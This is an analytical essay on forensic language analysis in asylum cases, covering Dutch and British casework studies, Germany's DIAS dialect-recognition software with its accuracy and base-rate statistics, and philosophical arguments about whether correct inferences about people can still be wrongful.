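In 2007, the Dutch parliament unintentionally produced better evidence about real casework when it granted an amnesty to a group of asylum seekers whose claims had failed. Some could now give their true identities without losing the right to stay, and a number admitted they had lied about where they came from. This let the IND check its old language reports against the new information in 124 cases. *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (Cambier-Langeveld, 2010) examined eight of these cases for which a counter-expert had also written a report.

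The IND's trained native speakers, working under a linguist, had rightly rejected the claimed origin in all eight cases. They also named the true country in six, and in one they named Iraq instead of Jordan. The counter-experts, all trained in linguistics, supported a false claim to some degree in five of their eight reports and said in two that the origin was impossible to determine. The only correct report came from the one counter-expert who was also a native speaker.

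Three of the cases bear directly on the linguists' argument, because they involved people who claimed to be Armenians from Azerbaijan and turned out to be from the Republic of Armenia. The Guidelines use this same pair of countries to show that nationality cannot be determined from language. The IND's analysts traced all three speakers to Armenia. Two of the counter-experts said that nobody could tell, much as the Guidelines advise, and the other had hardly any doubt that the speaker was from Azerbaijan. Either the native speakers heard differences that the linguists did not know about, or the IND tended to say "Armenia" whoever was speaking. Only recordings of genuine Armenians from Azerbaijan could show which explanation is right, and the eight cases include none.

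Verrips, in *LADO and the pressure to draw strong conclusions*, objected that all eight claimants in the comparison had lied and that the IND had caught them all. An analyst who rejected everybody would have scored just as well. The cases therefore give some idea of how well the analysts catch false claims, but not of how often they reject true ones. Verrips had an interest in the matter, since her company, De Taalstudio, supplies counter-expert reports, but her objection is sound. The linguist Helen Fraser (2011) argued in reply that the counter-experts did not meet the Guidelines' requirements, so their failures do not discredit the standard. This may be true, but at least one counter-expert had a leading part in writing the Guidelines.

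Cambier-Langeveld herself argued that only testing can show whether someone can do this work, and that qualifications, language background and confidence cannot. By then the two camps had begun to agree. In 2009 the international association of forensic phoneticians accepted that both linguists and native speakers could contribute if they had special training.

Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, argue for teams with an example from the 1970s. Police hunting a serial killer received a tape from a man who said he was the murderer. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed his accent in Sunderland, in north-east England, and asked local people to narrow it down to a district. The tape was a hoax, but when police caught the hoaxer in 2005, he lived within two miles of the area Ellis had picked.

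Speech can be a very good guide to origin, but Ellis had a monolingual speaker from a settled region, a national dialect survey to consult and thousands of neighbours to ask. An analyst judging a young Syrian who has spent years on the move has almost none of these advantages.

### Fifty Syrian cases

When Matras published his study of Verified's work, the debate shifted from who should analyse speech to how analysts should reason. The Home Office had made Verified its main supplier after criticism of Sprakab, including from the UK Supreme Court. Matras examined 50 reports from 2015 to 2017 on people who said they were Syrian, half on Arabic speakers and half on Kurmanji speakers. All 50 went against the applicant, and in every case the Home Office refused asylum and the applicant appealed.

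Fourteen people had written the reports, and none of them knew Arabic or Kurdish. Only one had specialised in phonetics. The native speakers had no linguistics degrees, and the same Syrian often assessed both Arabic and Kurmanji, for applicants from all over the country. The reports repeatedly cited the same few academic works. None of the works on Kurmanji contained data from Syria, so Verified assumed that a form recorded in the Iraqi dialect was absent from the Syrian one.

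Each report tested the applicant's stated origin against one alternative, which was Cairo for every Arabic speaker and, with one exception, the south-eastern dialect for every Kurmanji speaker. Matras could not work out how the evidence led to the verdicts. In one report on a man from Qamishli, 24 of 45 examples fitted his claim by Verified's own count, but the conclusion was "most likely inconsistent". Verified may have given some features more weight, but the reports did not explain any weighting.

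The format also made no allowance for people who had lived in more than one country. One young man said that he had left Aleppo at 13 and moved to Egypt. His speech had both Syrian and Egyptian features, consistent with his account, but Verified decided that he was Egyptian. A tribunal eventually rejected that finding because Verified had ignored his years in Egypt in its report and could not explain the Syrian features. Matras learned the outcome of nine of the 50 appeals, and the applicants had won eight of them.

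Those victories do not show how often the reports were wrong. Matras saw only reports that lawyers had chosen to challenge, a tiny part of the thousands the Home Office bought, and an appeal judge's decision does not establish where someone was born. His study is much better evidence that some reports were badly reasoned than that most were wrong about origin.

Matras proposed that a linguist who knows the language should describe all the regional features in a recording, map where each occurs, and see where the maps overlap. Under this proposal, the applicant would also tell stories, which bring out more grammar than descriptions of a house, and say set phrases for comparison with a public database. In one case, the phrases of a man from Daraa closely matched those of a recorded speaker from the town, although Verified had judged Cairo more likely. The judge preferred Matras's approach.

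### The practitioners' reply

Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, answered that Matras had replaced two hypotheses with one, the applicant's own story. They argue that speech that fits a story is weak evidence for it, because the same speech may fit a different story just as well. An expert has to weigh the claim against a rival, as in a likelihood ratio, and considering the claim alone invites confirmation bias. In 2018 a Dutch court had dismissed a counter-expert's findings on these grounds.

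Hoskin and colleagues also warned that applicants can change their stories to fit the evidence. One woman said that she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji, but the analyst heard non-native features in her speech. The counter-expert suggested that these came from speaking Assyrian as a child, which she had not mentioned in her original statements. Hoskin and colleagues say that similar additions are fairly common in Dutch appeals, such as a stay in a refugee camp, a grandparent from elsewhere, or a habit of watching foreign television. Since nobody can measure how such contacts affect a given person's speech, they want experts to test only the claim about the main place where the applicant grew up.

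Matras's database was also criticized for containing only three speakers of Syrian Arabic, which is far too few to show what is normal in Daraa or anywhere else.

Hoskin and colleagues are right about the logic of evidence, and their criticism also applies to Verified. The company says it first tests whether the speech fits the claimed origin and looks for an alternative only if it does not, so its favourable reports may never consider one. But this logic does not justify the reports that Matras criticised. To weigh the speech of the young man from Aleppo, an expert would need to know how much Egyptian Arabic a Syrian picks up after moving to Egypt at 13. If nobody knows, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio, and a report that calls him Egyptian is as speculative as one that calls him Syrian. Hoskin and colleagues point out that the applicant bears the burden of proof, which may decide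 the case in law but does not make an uninformative recording evidence against him.

The same reasoning supports the Guidelines in the case of the man from Derik. If people on both sides of the border talk alike, comparing two hypotheses leads to the answer the linguists recommended in 2004, which is that language cannot help determine which side he is from.

The reply did not address the details of the 50 cases. Matras had refused to release his data, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations, and the Home Office would not release them either. Outsiders therefore cannot check his account of the reports, and Verified's defenders have not refuted it. Verified welcomed the reply in Mynewsdesk's *Language analysis still under strain* and complained that Matras assesses dialects he does not speak natively. In *LADO a conflict of paradigms*, Matras (2023) still objects to making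 analysts choose between two preset answers.

Both sides think the work is done too cheaply. Hoskin and colleagues calculate from figures Matras published that Britain paid about £252 per report, and they doubt any firm can ensure quality at that price. They recommend at least doubling it.

### Why the error rate is unknown

The only official attempts to measure accuracy in real cases that Wilson could find date from the 1990s. Sweden's migration board and Eqvator looked at people whom Sweden had sent to the country indicated by a language analysis, and counted a success if that country let them in. They reported 78 successes out of 90 in 1996 and 40 out of 49 in 1998. A further check in 1999, on African speakers of English, found 40 out of 45. Eqvator was helping to evaluate its own analyses, and the measure was poor because border guards may admit someone who is not a citizen or turn away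 someone who is.

Better answers are scarce because officials order an analysis when a person has no reliable documents, so there is usually nothing to compare it with. People who win asylum under a false origin have good reason to stay quiet, and people who are refused may tell the truth for years without being believed. The Dutch amnesty was valuable because it briefly removed the reason to lie, but the IND learned only about people who came forward, and some may still have had reasons to hide where they were from.

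Disagreement between experts gives a rough indication of how often reports are wrong. Hoskin and colleagues, using an estimate by Verrips, say that counter-experts contradict the agencies 40% to 70% of the time. When two reports give opposite answers about a claim, at least one is wrong. If all these disagreements were of that kind, at least 20% to 35% of the reports in contested cases would be wrong. The calculation does not show which side wrote the wrong reports, and contested cases are probably harder than most.

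A proper test would use speakers with documented histories from both sides of the relevant borders, including people who have moved between countries. Some would give their true origin and others a false one, and the agencies would process the recordings as usual without knowing which was which. Wilson designed a study of the agencies' practices and proposed it to five of them, but it never took place because too few would cooperate.

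No government knows how many of the people it sends for language analysis are telling the truth, and even a good test would leave that unknown. If only one applicant in five were lying, analysts who caught 90% of false claims and wrongly rejected 10% of true ones would be mistaken in about three of every ten rejections.

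## The view that an inference is useful as one indication among several

Officials who use language analysis rarely claim that it proves where someone comes from. They argue that an asylum office must decide every application, including those from people without papers, and that an imperfect clue can help as long as nobody relies on it alone. Germany has taken this idea furthest. Its asylum agency, BAMF, runs applicants' speech through the DIAS software before interviewing them.

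### The authorities' case

BAMF uses DIAS for applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or equivalent, or whose papers look doubtful. It still has to decide which country these applicants come from, because it judges the danger they face by the conditions there. Some applicants lie about their origin. When BAMF announced the first tests, the Associated Press reported in *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) that officials were worried about people from other Arab countries claiming to be Syrian.

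BAMF had also recently granted protection to a German soldier and alleged far-right extremist, known as Franco A., who had posed as a Syrian refugee. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* (2017) reports that at the software's launch in July 2017, the government's refugee commissioner, Frank-Jürgen Weise, said it would have exposed him. This was a poor example, because Franco A. had spoken French to BAMF instead of Arabic, which an interviewer could have found odd without any software.

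The government made a better case the next year in a written answer to the Bundestag, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). It said that dialect is often the only indication of origin apart from applicants' own statements. A result available before the interview also helps the official decide what to ask. If someone claims to come from Aleppo but the software classifies their dialect as Iraqi, the official can ask where their parents grew up and where else they have lived, and may hear an innocent explanation.

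Between 2020 and mid-2023, officials recorded that the DIAS result supported the applicant's account in 76% to 81% of cases, which gives an honest person without papers some backing. According to a second written answer, the Bundestag's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* of August 2022, DIAS cost about €831,000 in 2021, when BAMF used it 15,052 times. That is about €55 per use, compared with the roughly £252 that Britain was paying for a report by human analysts. The German government says that DIAS has often saved it from ordering such reports, but BAMF does not count how many it orders, so outsiders cannot check the saving.

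### From a picture to a percentage

In BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022), staff begin by entering the applicant's file number and personal number. Juliane Beck describes the rest in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). A staff member dials an internal telephone number, and the applicant spends two to three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue, as fluently and in as much detail as they can. Since the picture supplies the topic, the applicant has little reason to mention a home town or a local dish, and the software has to rely almost entirely on style cues.

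DIAS then compares the recording with a statistical model of each dialect it covers. It uses the frequency of different speech sounds, some features of syntax, and an *i-vector*, a short list of numbers that sums up how a recording differs from average speech. The software also has models of 19 other languages, which help it recognise speech in none of its target dialects.

The result is a set of percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Staff put this report on file, and the interviewing official reads it beforehand. If it points to a different country from the one the applicant named, BAMF's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, require the official to raise the contradiction and let the applicant respond. No linguist checks the software's analysis, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom-of-information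 request. If doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can order an expert report based on a new speech sample of about 30 minutes, but it does so only in exceptional cases.

"85% Gulf" means that DIAS rated Gulf Arabic by far the best match among the varieties it covers. The figure is easily misread as an 85% chance that the applicant comes from a Gulf state, but that probability also depends on how many applicants come from there and how many people from elsewhere speak in a similar way.

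### How accurate it is

DIAS now covers five groups of Arabic dialects, plus Dari and Farsi, the closely related Persian varieties of Afghanistan and Iran. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and stopped using it the following April. The 2022 answer to the Bundestag gives these figures:

| Variety | Training recordings | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% for Arabic overall |
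| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | |
| Farsi | 1,759 | 73% for Farsi and Dari |
| Dari | 614 | |
| Pashto (until April 2023) | 5,404 | 78% |

Officials have given inconsistent figures for the Arabic rate. In 2018 the government put it at about 85%, and at over 90% for Levantine. In 2022 it said the rate had been about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and had only reached 85% after BAMF retrained the models in 2021. The Bundestag's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a third answer from November 2023, gave 87%, but Beck cites BAMF's current claim as "up to 85%". The differences are small, but they suggest that nobody has kept a careful public record of what the software can do.

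These rates come from test recordings. In 2018 BAMF was testing on several hundred Arabic samples that language experts had labelled and that were not in the training data. It also had experts check a sample of real results, and said the findings agreed with the tests. Testing on separate recordings is good practice, but the government has not said whether the speakers resembled asylum seekers, many of whom have lived in several countries or come from border regions where dialects mix. If the samples were clear examples of each dialect, accuracy in real use would be lower.

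A good average can also hide very poor results for particular countries. Among applicants who said they were from Yemen, officials recorded that the result failed to support the claim in 8.7% of cases in 2021 and 72.2% in the first half of 2022. These percentages could come from as few as 23 and 18 cases, but the jump is still much too big to be chance. A change in the software, or in how officials matched its dialect groups to countries, is a more likely cause than a surge in false claims within months. The official recognition rate was rising during this period. DIAS has no model of Sudanese Arabic, and among applicants who said they were from Sudan, the share of unsupportive results rose from 36% in 2020 to 71% in early 2022.

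The software's lowest published accuracy rate, 73%, is for Dari and Farsi, and Afghans are the largest group BAMF uses it on. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which sold BAMF most of its training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". Liberman says he is no expert on Persian, and 73% on a test is much better than "hopeless" suggests. But it still means more than one error in four, and that rate doesn't account for Afghans who grew up in Iran.

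Linguists last checked the training data properly in 2023, according to Beck, and BAMF has bought no new recordings from outside since. Dialects change little in three years, so the age of the data matters less than whether the recordings ever represented the people BAMF tests.

An independent evaluation might have answered that question. BAMF had expected evaluation results by mid-2018, but in December 2018 the government said that no scientific evaluation was under way and that it planned one. BAMF said the same in July 2022. TH Nürnberg, a technical university, carried out an evaluation in 2024. When Beck wrote in June 2026, the results were unpublished and had no release date.

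### What an 85% rate means for an applicant

Suppose BAMF tests 1,000 applicants and the software is right 85% of the time, whether or not the stated origin is true. The table shows the results if 5% of the applicants state a false origin, and if 20% do.

| | 5% false claims | 20% false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a false claim | 50 | 200 |
| … whose result contradicts it | 42.5 | 170 |
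| Applicants with a true claim | 950 | 800 |
| … whose result contradicts it | 142.5 | 120 |
| All contradicted applicants | 185 | 290 |
| Share of these who made a false claim | 23% | 59% |

In the 5% case, more than three-quarters of the applicants whom the software contradicts are telling the truth. The likelihood ratio is 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, in both cases. If the software were right 73% of the time, as for Dari and Farsi, 12% of the applicants it contradicted in the 5% case would have made a false claim.

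These numbers partly support the authorities. An official who has time to question 185 people closely will find far more false claims among those whom DIAS contradicts than among 185 people picked at random. A supportive result also lowers the chance of a false claim from 5% to about 1%. But an official who refused everyone with a contradictory result would turn away 142 honest people to catch 42 making false claims.

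BAMF's searches of applicants' phones give a rough estimate of the share of false claims. From January to October 2018, those searches confirmed the person's stated identity in about 32% of cases, refuted it in about 2%, and produced nothing usable in the rest. About 6% of the usable results therefore contradicted the applicant. Over a similar period, officials recorded 427 of 2,333 DIAS results, or 18%, as not supporting the applicant. If 6% of claims were false and the software were right 85% of the time, the expected figure would be 19%. The two figures are close, but the phone searches covered many nationalities that DIAS did not, and a phone may reveal little about where its owner grew up.

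The same DIAS results fit very different rates of lying. In 2022, 22% of results did not support the applicant. If the software was 85% accurate for both true and false claims, 10% of the claims were false. But if it wrongly contradicted 22% of honest applicants, the figure would be the same with no false claims. About 30% of people who said they were Syrian got an unsupportive result, compared with 3% to 11% of those who said they were Moroccan. Officials may see this as proof that many people pretend to be Syrian, but the same gap would be expected if speech varies more within Syria, or if the software classifies speech from the east of the country as Iraqi.

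The software is almost certainly not equally accurate for true and false claims, since its recognition rate measures only how often it picks the right dialect. A Moroccan who claims to be Syrian escapes notice only if the software mistakes Maghrebi speech for Levantine. If its errors were spread evenly over the other four Arabic groups, the software would catch 96% of such claims. A Lebanese applicant who claims to be Syrian already speaks a Levantine dialect, so the software would miss nearly all such claims. It may also wrongly contradict an honest Syrian from the Iraqi border most of the time. The 85% figure is at best an average over these very different cases.

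### "Neither confirm nor refute"

The latest official figures come from the government's answer of 20 November 2026, *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundestag, 2026).

| Year | Uses of DIAS | First asylum applications | Uses per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
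| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026 (to 31 October) | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

(The government had earlier given 29,632 uses for 2022. It revises its figures as case records change.)

Use of DIAS fell by 88% between 2023 and 2024, far more than the number of applications did. Most offices almost stopped using it. The Gießen office went from about 3,300 uses to about 12, and five offices accounted for 86% of all uses in 2024. BAMF had already stopped using it for Pashto to speed up the many Afghan cases, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DIAS saves time. However, use is rising again relative to applications, and a government bill summarised in the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would expand the use of AI in migration offices generally.

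In the same answer, the government states that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute what applicants say about their origin. It describes the results as only supplementary hints that do not bind officials. It had used almost the same words in 2022, adding that the results are not proof. This position is far more modest than Weise's claim that the software would have unmasked Franco A. It is also hard to reconcile with BAMF's internal instructions to staff, according to which the method can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin.

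The government's statement presumably means that no DIAS result is conclusive on its own. Taken literally, it would make DIAS pointless, because a result that counted neither for nor against a claim would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help an official choose questions. Treating no result as conclusive is sensible, but the effect of a result then depends on how much weight officials give it, and the government leaves this to each official. Beck found that BAMF could not say how much weight the results carry in decisions.

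BAMF also often has fewer indications than the phrase "one indication among several" suggests. If dialect is frequently the only evidence besides the applicant's own account, as the government said in 2018, there are often only two. Other indications may not be independent either. BAMF also runs Arabic names through software that estimates how common they are in the claimed country. In 2022 the result supported the applicant 26% of the time, failed to do so 25% of the time, and was otherwise unusable. An honest applicant from a Syrian minority may have both an unusual name and an unusual accent because of their background. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.7, would together multiply the odds that a claim is false by 32. If both have the same cause, the second adds little or nothing, but an official who sees two warnings in the file may well count both.

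### Whether officials can resist a wrong result

The authorities rely on human judgment to correct the software's mistakes. In the example with 5% false claims, the software's results contradict the true claims of 142 honest applicants. If interviews clear 90% of them, 14 remain under suspicion. If interviews clear only half, 71 remain under suspicion, which is more than the number of people who lied.

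Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give reason to worry. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people carry out tasks in a flight simulator, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Those with the computer often followed its wrong advice, even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be fully reliable. They did so despite having several indications available, as an asylum official is supposed to have.

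Expertise helps people resist a wrong suggestion from software, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 45%. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the scan, but a German official who speaks no Arabic cannot tell from a recording that the software has confused two dialects.

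Results from public administration are somewhat more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. People did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This does not show that they resisted bad advice, since people can also trust experts too much. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The experiment with civil servants did not replicate that finding. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, and officials may become more careful once they have seen a system fail.

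Unlike these experiments, an asylum interview gives the official hours with the applicant, which could make the official's judgment better or worse. The official can learn a great deal that was not available to the software, but has also read the DIAS result first. Manzotti finds it hard to believe that this creates no prejudice. An official who expects a lie may ask harder questions, and most people contradict themselves under hard questioning. The official may then treat those contradictions as separate evidence, despite having looked for them only because of the DIAS result.

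Evidence from real asylum decisions is limited. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some cases. Members of parliament have cited press reports of staff using it for languages it did not cover and making recordings that were too short. In 2018 they asked how often a negative result had led to a rejection, and the government had no information. Beck found no pending court cases about DIAS, but that is weak evidence that the software causes no problems, because applicants learn very little about how it reached its result. The British refusals that Matras studied do not show how often officials disregard an unfavourable report, because lawyers had picked those cases to appeal.

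After each interview, BAMF officials are supposed to record whether the DIAS result supported the applicant's account. By November 2018, the Heidelberg office had recorded an unsupportive result in 2 of 354 cases, and the Suhl office in 98 of 292. Differences in applicants' nationalities do not explain the gap. If every nationality had received unsupportive results at its Germany-wide rate for 2020, the figures would have been roughly 15% for Heidelberg and 19% for Suhl, instead of 0.6% and 34%. Officials in the two offices probably read or recorded similar results very differently. Some may have ignored contradictions while others took slight ones seriously. An applicant's prospects should not depend on how the local office treats these results.

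Training might reduce such differences. In 2023, members of parliament asked how BAMF deals with automation bias. The government described special courses and a second human check, but these were for a different program, which searches interview transcripts for security concerns. Beck reports that staff receive no specific training on automation bias for DIAS and are not properly taught how the system works or where it fails.

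### The forensic version

Forensic scientists agree that evidence can be useful without being conclusive, but they also want the expert to state how strong it is and to show by testing that the stated strength is right. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), by Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, sets out how to do this when a court needs to know whether two recordings are of the same person. The expert reports a likelihood ratio, using a system already tested on speakers from the relevant population, recorded under conditions like those of the case. For DIAS, this would mean testing on people who have spent months or years in transit, describing pictures over a BAMF telephone.

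The strength of a DIAS result as evidence depends on which other origin the official suspects. Suppose tests showed that DIAS gives "Levantine" as the best match for 90% of Syrians, 90% of Lebanese people and 4% of Moroccans. A Levantine result would then be 22.5 times as probable for a Syrian as for a Moroccan, so it would be strong evidence that an applicant was Syrian rather than Moroccan. It would not help an official who suspected that the applicant was Lebanese, because it would be equally probable for both groups. The DIAS report currently gives the same percentages in both situations, so the official has to work out how much the result matters in each.

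Testing can also show whether a system exaggerates. Forensic scientists use a score called the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Applied to claims about origin, with LR as the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true, the formula is:

**C = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true claims + average of log₂(1 + LR) over false claims]**

By this measure, a perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. A system that is right 85% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and accurately reports ratios of 5.7 for or against it, scores 0.61. If the same system reported ratios of 100 instead, it would score 1.01, slightly worse than having no evidence at all. The score depends on how much weight people give a result as well as how often it is right, so an official who treats an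 85% reliable result as almost certain would do better without it.

BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment of DIAS, partly because applicants might practise the sounds and sentence patterns of a more favourable country. This concern is reasonable for technical details, though it also implies that a determined liar can fool the software. It is much weaker for error rates, which would not help anyone imitate an accent. The government has been overcautious before. In 2018 it classified the number of training recordings for each dialect, saying liars could exploit the information, but it published the numbers in 2022.

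### What would show whether DIAS helps

BAMF probably already has some of the necessary data, since it notes that its statistics change when applicants hand in passports after the test. For those applicants, it could publish how often DIAS had contradicted an origin that turned out to be true, by country and, where possible, by region. People who can obtain a passport may differ from those who cannot, but the figures would still be a much better guide to false alarms than a recognition rate from test recordings. Data on applicants whose claims later proved false would show how many lies the software misses, though only among those that came to light. The figures would need to use the software's own percentages, not just officials' later judgments of whether a result was supportive.

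Even if DIAS is accurate, it is only worth having if it improves decisions. Because its use dropped suddenly, researchers could test this by comparing offices such as Gießen, which almost stopped using it in 2024, with Heidelberg, which still used it about 1,650 times that year. If DIAS helps, the offices that gave it up should since have needed longer interviews or more expert reports, or lost more appeals over applicants' origins, than those that kept it. The comparison would have to account for differences in the nationalities each office handles and for why some offices stopped.

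BAMF could measure the effect on officials more directly by withholding the DIAS result from a random group of them until after the interview. These officials would write down where they thought the applicant came from, then read the result and record whether they had changed their minds. If a passport turned up later, BAMF could check whether the change had made the official's opinion more accurate. Comparing this group's first opinions with those of officials who had seen the result in advance would show whether it had influenced the interview.

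## The view that inferring is a wrong even when the guess is correct

If BAMF ran such tests and found DIAS nearly always right, most of the linguists' objections would no longer apply. Other critics, mainly lawyers and philosophers, would still ask what entitles anyone to infer facts that people have not disclosed about themselves.

### Three versions of the argument

The mildest version leaves room for many inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose that companies and authorities should have to justify "high-risk" inferences before making them on a large scale. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and feeds into an important decision. The organisation would have to explain:

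1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Accuracy matters only to the third point. A phone company that could detect Parkinson's disease from customers' calls without error would still have to explain why a call about a bill is a fair source of medical information, and why a phone company needs that information. Wachter and Mittelstadt add that the damage to privacy must be in proportion to the benefit, and they don't want the company to judge this alone. They also reject the defence that customers have come to expect such inferences, because a practice can become normal without being justified. They don't say exactly where the limits lie, and in their summary for the Oxford Internet Institute they call for further work on when it is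 acceptable to infer, for example, someone's mental health from how they click.

In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) argues that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. He defines a violation of someone's *predictive privacy* as using data about many other people to predict something sensitive about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, when the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. A second paper with the same main title (Mühlhoff, 2023) loosens the last condition, requiring only that the prediction *could* lead to unequal treatment. Under both definitions, a correct prediction can be as much of a violation as a false one.

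Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, want to ban software that infers a person's character, abilities, prospects or protected status (such as race) from the body or behaviour, explicitly including the voice. They compare it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from people's faces. They oppose safeguards such as consent and human review because they think these make the practice look respectable. They argue that if officials graded people's worth by measuring their skulls, appointing a supervisor would not solve the problem.

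Stark and Hutson's case is empirical as well as moral, because they also say that such software predicts no better than chance and that nobody can reliably judge character from outward signs. If that were true of every such program, there would be few correct guesses to object to. But accents do carry information about where people grew up. Against an accurate program, Stark and Hutson can argue only that sorting people by their bodies and behaviour is unjust. That argument is much more persuasive against software that scores job applicants' characters from their intonation than against software that recognises a dialect.

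None of these writers thinks that every inference is wrong. Mühlhoff even leaves open whether a prediction violates anything if nobody acts on it.

### What a correct guess can do

The critics object to several different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Even a correct inference can take away people's control over what others know about them. Imagine a teacher with early Parkinson's disease who has told her family but not her school. If the software that transcribes staff meetings detects the disease in her voice and alerts the head, she loses the choice of whom to tell and when. Keeping her medical records private doesn't prevent this, because she has to speak to do her job. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that people used to have some idea of how their behaviour would look to others, but cannot foresee what software will infer from it. Software might also detect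 a disease in someone who doesn't know they have it. Mühlhoff points out, using the example of an incurable genetic disease, that some people never want to know.

People seem to care about this control even when they don't feel anyone has invaded their privacy. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, let 303 people in the EU see what the language model GPT-4o associated with their names. Participants did not consider 87% of the outputs a violation of privacy, yet 72% of participants wanted the option to erase or correct what it had produced about them. But they had mostly chosen to test harmless traits such as hair colour, and fewer than 3% tested medical conditions. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a correct guess about an illness.

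A correct guess can also penalize someone for what other people do. Suppose a bank correctly infers from callers' accents that they grew up in a region where 12% of borrowers default, compared with 6% elsewhere, and charges them all a higher rate. The bank is right about both the callers' origins and the default rates, but 88 out of every 100 of these borrowers will repay in full, and they pay extra because of where they grew up. Mühlhoff calls the step from a fact about a population to a prediction about one person the "prediction gap". Wachter and Mittelstadt note that German law once restricted a similar practice by barring lenders from predicting default from an address alone. Taken strictly, the objection to such predictions would rule out most insurance and much preventive medicine. Mühlhoff accepts that society has to weigh predictive privacy against useful applications, which makes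 his principle more workable but less distinctive.

Sometimes a person could explain why a correct guess shouldn't count against them but never gets the chance. An employer's software might correctly infer from a recorded interview that an applicant once had a stroke. He could explain that he has recovered and that his doctor has cleared him for work, but he receives only a standard rejection. Wachter and Mittelstadt would let him challenge the inference as irrelevant or invasive, and not only as false. This would be a modest right, since the employer could hear him out and still reject him. Asylum applicants in Germany already have something like it, because officials must raise a contradictory DIAS result in the interview.

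Finally, people may keep quiet because they expect software to recognise them. Anonymous peer review lets academics criticise colleagues who may later decide on their job applications. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 can identify who wrote more than half of such reviews, so a junior researcher may now soften a harsh review or decline to write it. This can happen even if nobody runs the model on the review, as long as the researcher believes that it would get the name right. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn of self-censorship, but the evidence they cite, including a 2013 report on American writers by the free-speech organisation PEN America, concerns surveillance. Fear of inference plausibly has the same effect, but those studies did not test it.

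### Friends, doctors and dictation software

People who know Glasgow can hardly help recognising a Glaswegian accent. The principle that Mainz (2022) defends in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* would allow this. It holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals that his kidneys don't work. Tom draws the conclusion. Smith would rather he hadn't, but it is hard to see what Tom did wrong. Mainz says the same about a data scientist who uses a model trained on public data to predict his neighbour's vote from the neighbour's pickup truck. He argues that if each step was legitimate, the result must be too. He adds that if drawing a conclusion could violate someone's rights, then so could having a thought.

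The argument is convincing about Tom, but it protects companies less than it seems to. Mainz suggests that Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately if he had asked about the dialysis knowing that Smith did not understand what the answer would reveal. A company that invites customers to chat with a voice assistant so that it can secretly listen for signs of illness does much the same. The principle also covers only the inference, not how it is used. Mainz accepts that discriminatory conduct can violate rights even if racist thoughts do not, so his argument does not excuse the bank that charges people more because of their accents.

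He does disagree with the critics about the teacher. On his principle, if the school obtained the recording of her voice legitimately, it did not violate her privacy by detecting her illness, however much she minded. He argues that someone who gives up privacy over a piece of information also gives it up over whatever follows from it. Kidney failure follows from dialysis, at least for anyone with medical training, but a Republican vote only probably follows from a pickup truck, and only for someone with data on many other drivers. It is much less clear that the neighbour gave up his privacy over his vote by telling someone about his truck.

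Mühlhoff concedes that bank advisers and personnel staff were making guesses about people long before AI. But he argues that a few powerful organisations can now make them about everybody at once. A customer turned away by one prejudiced bank manager can try another bank, but that will not help if every bank uses the same software.

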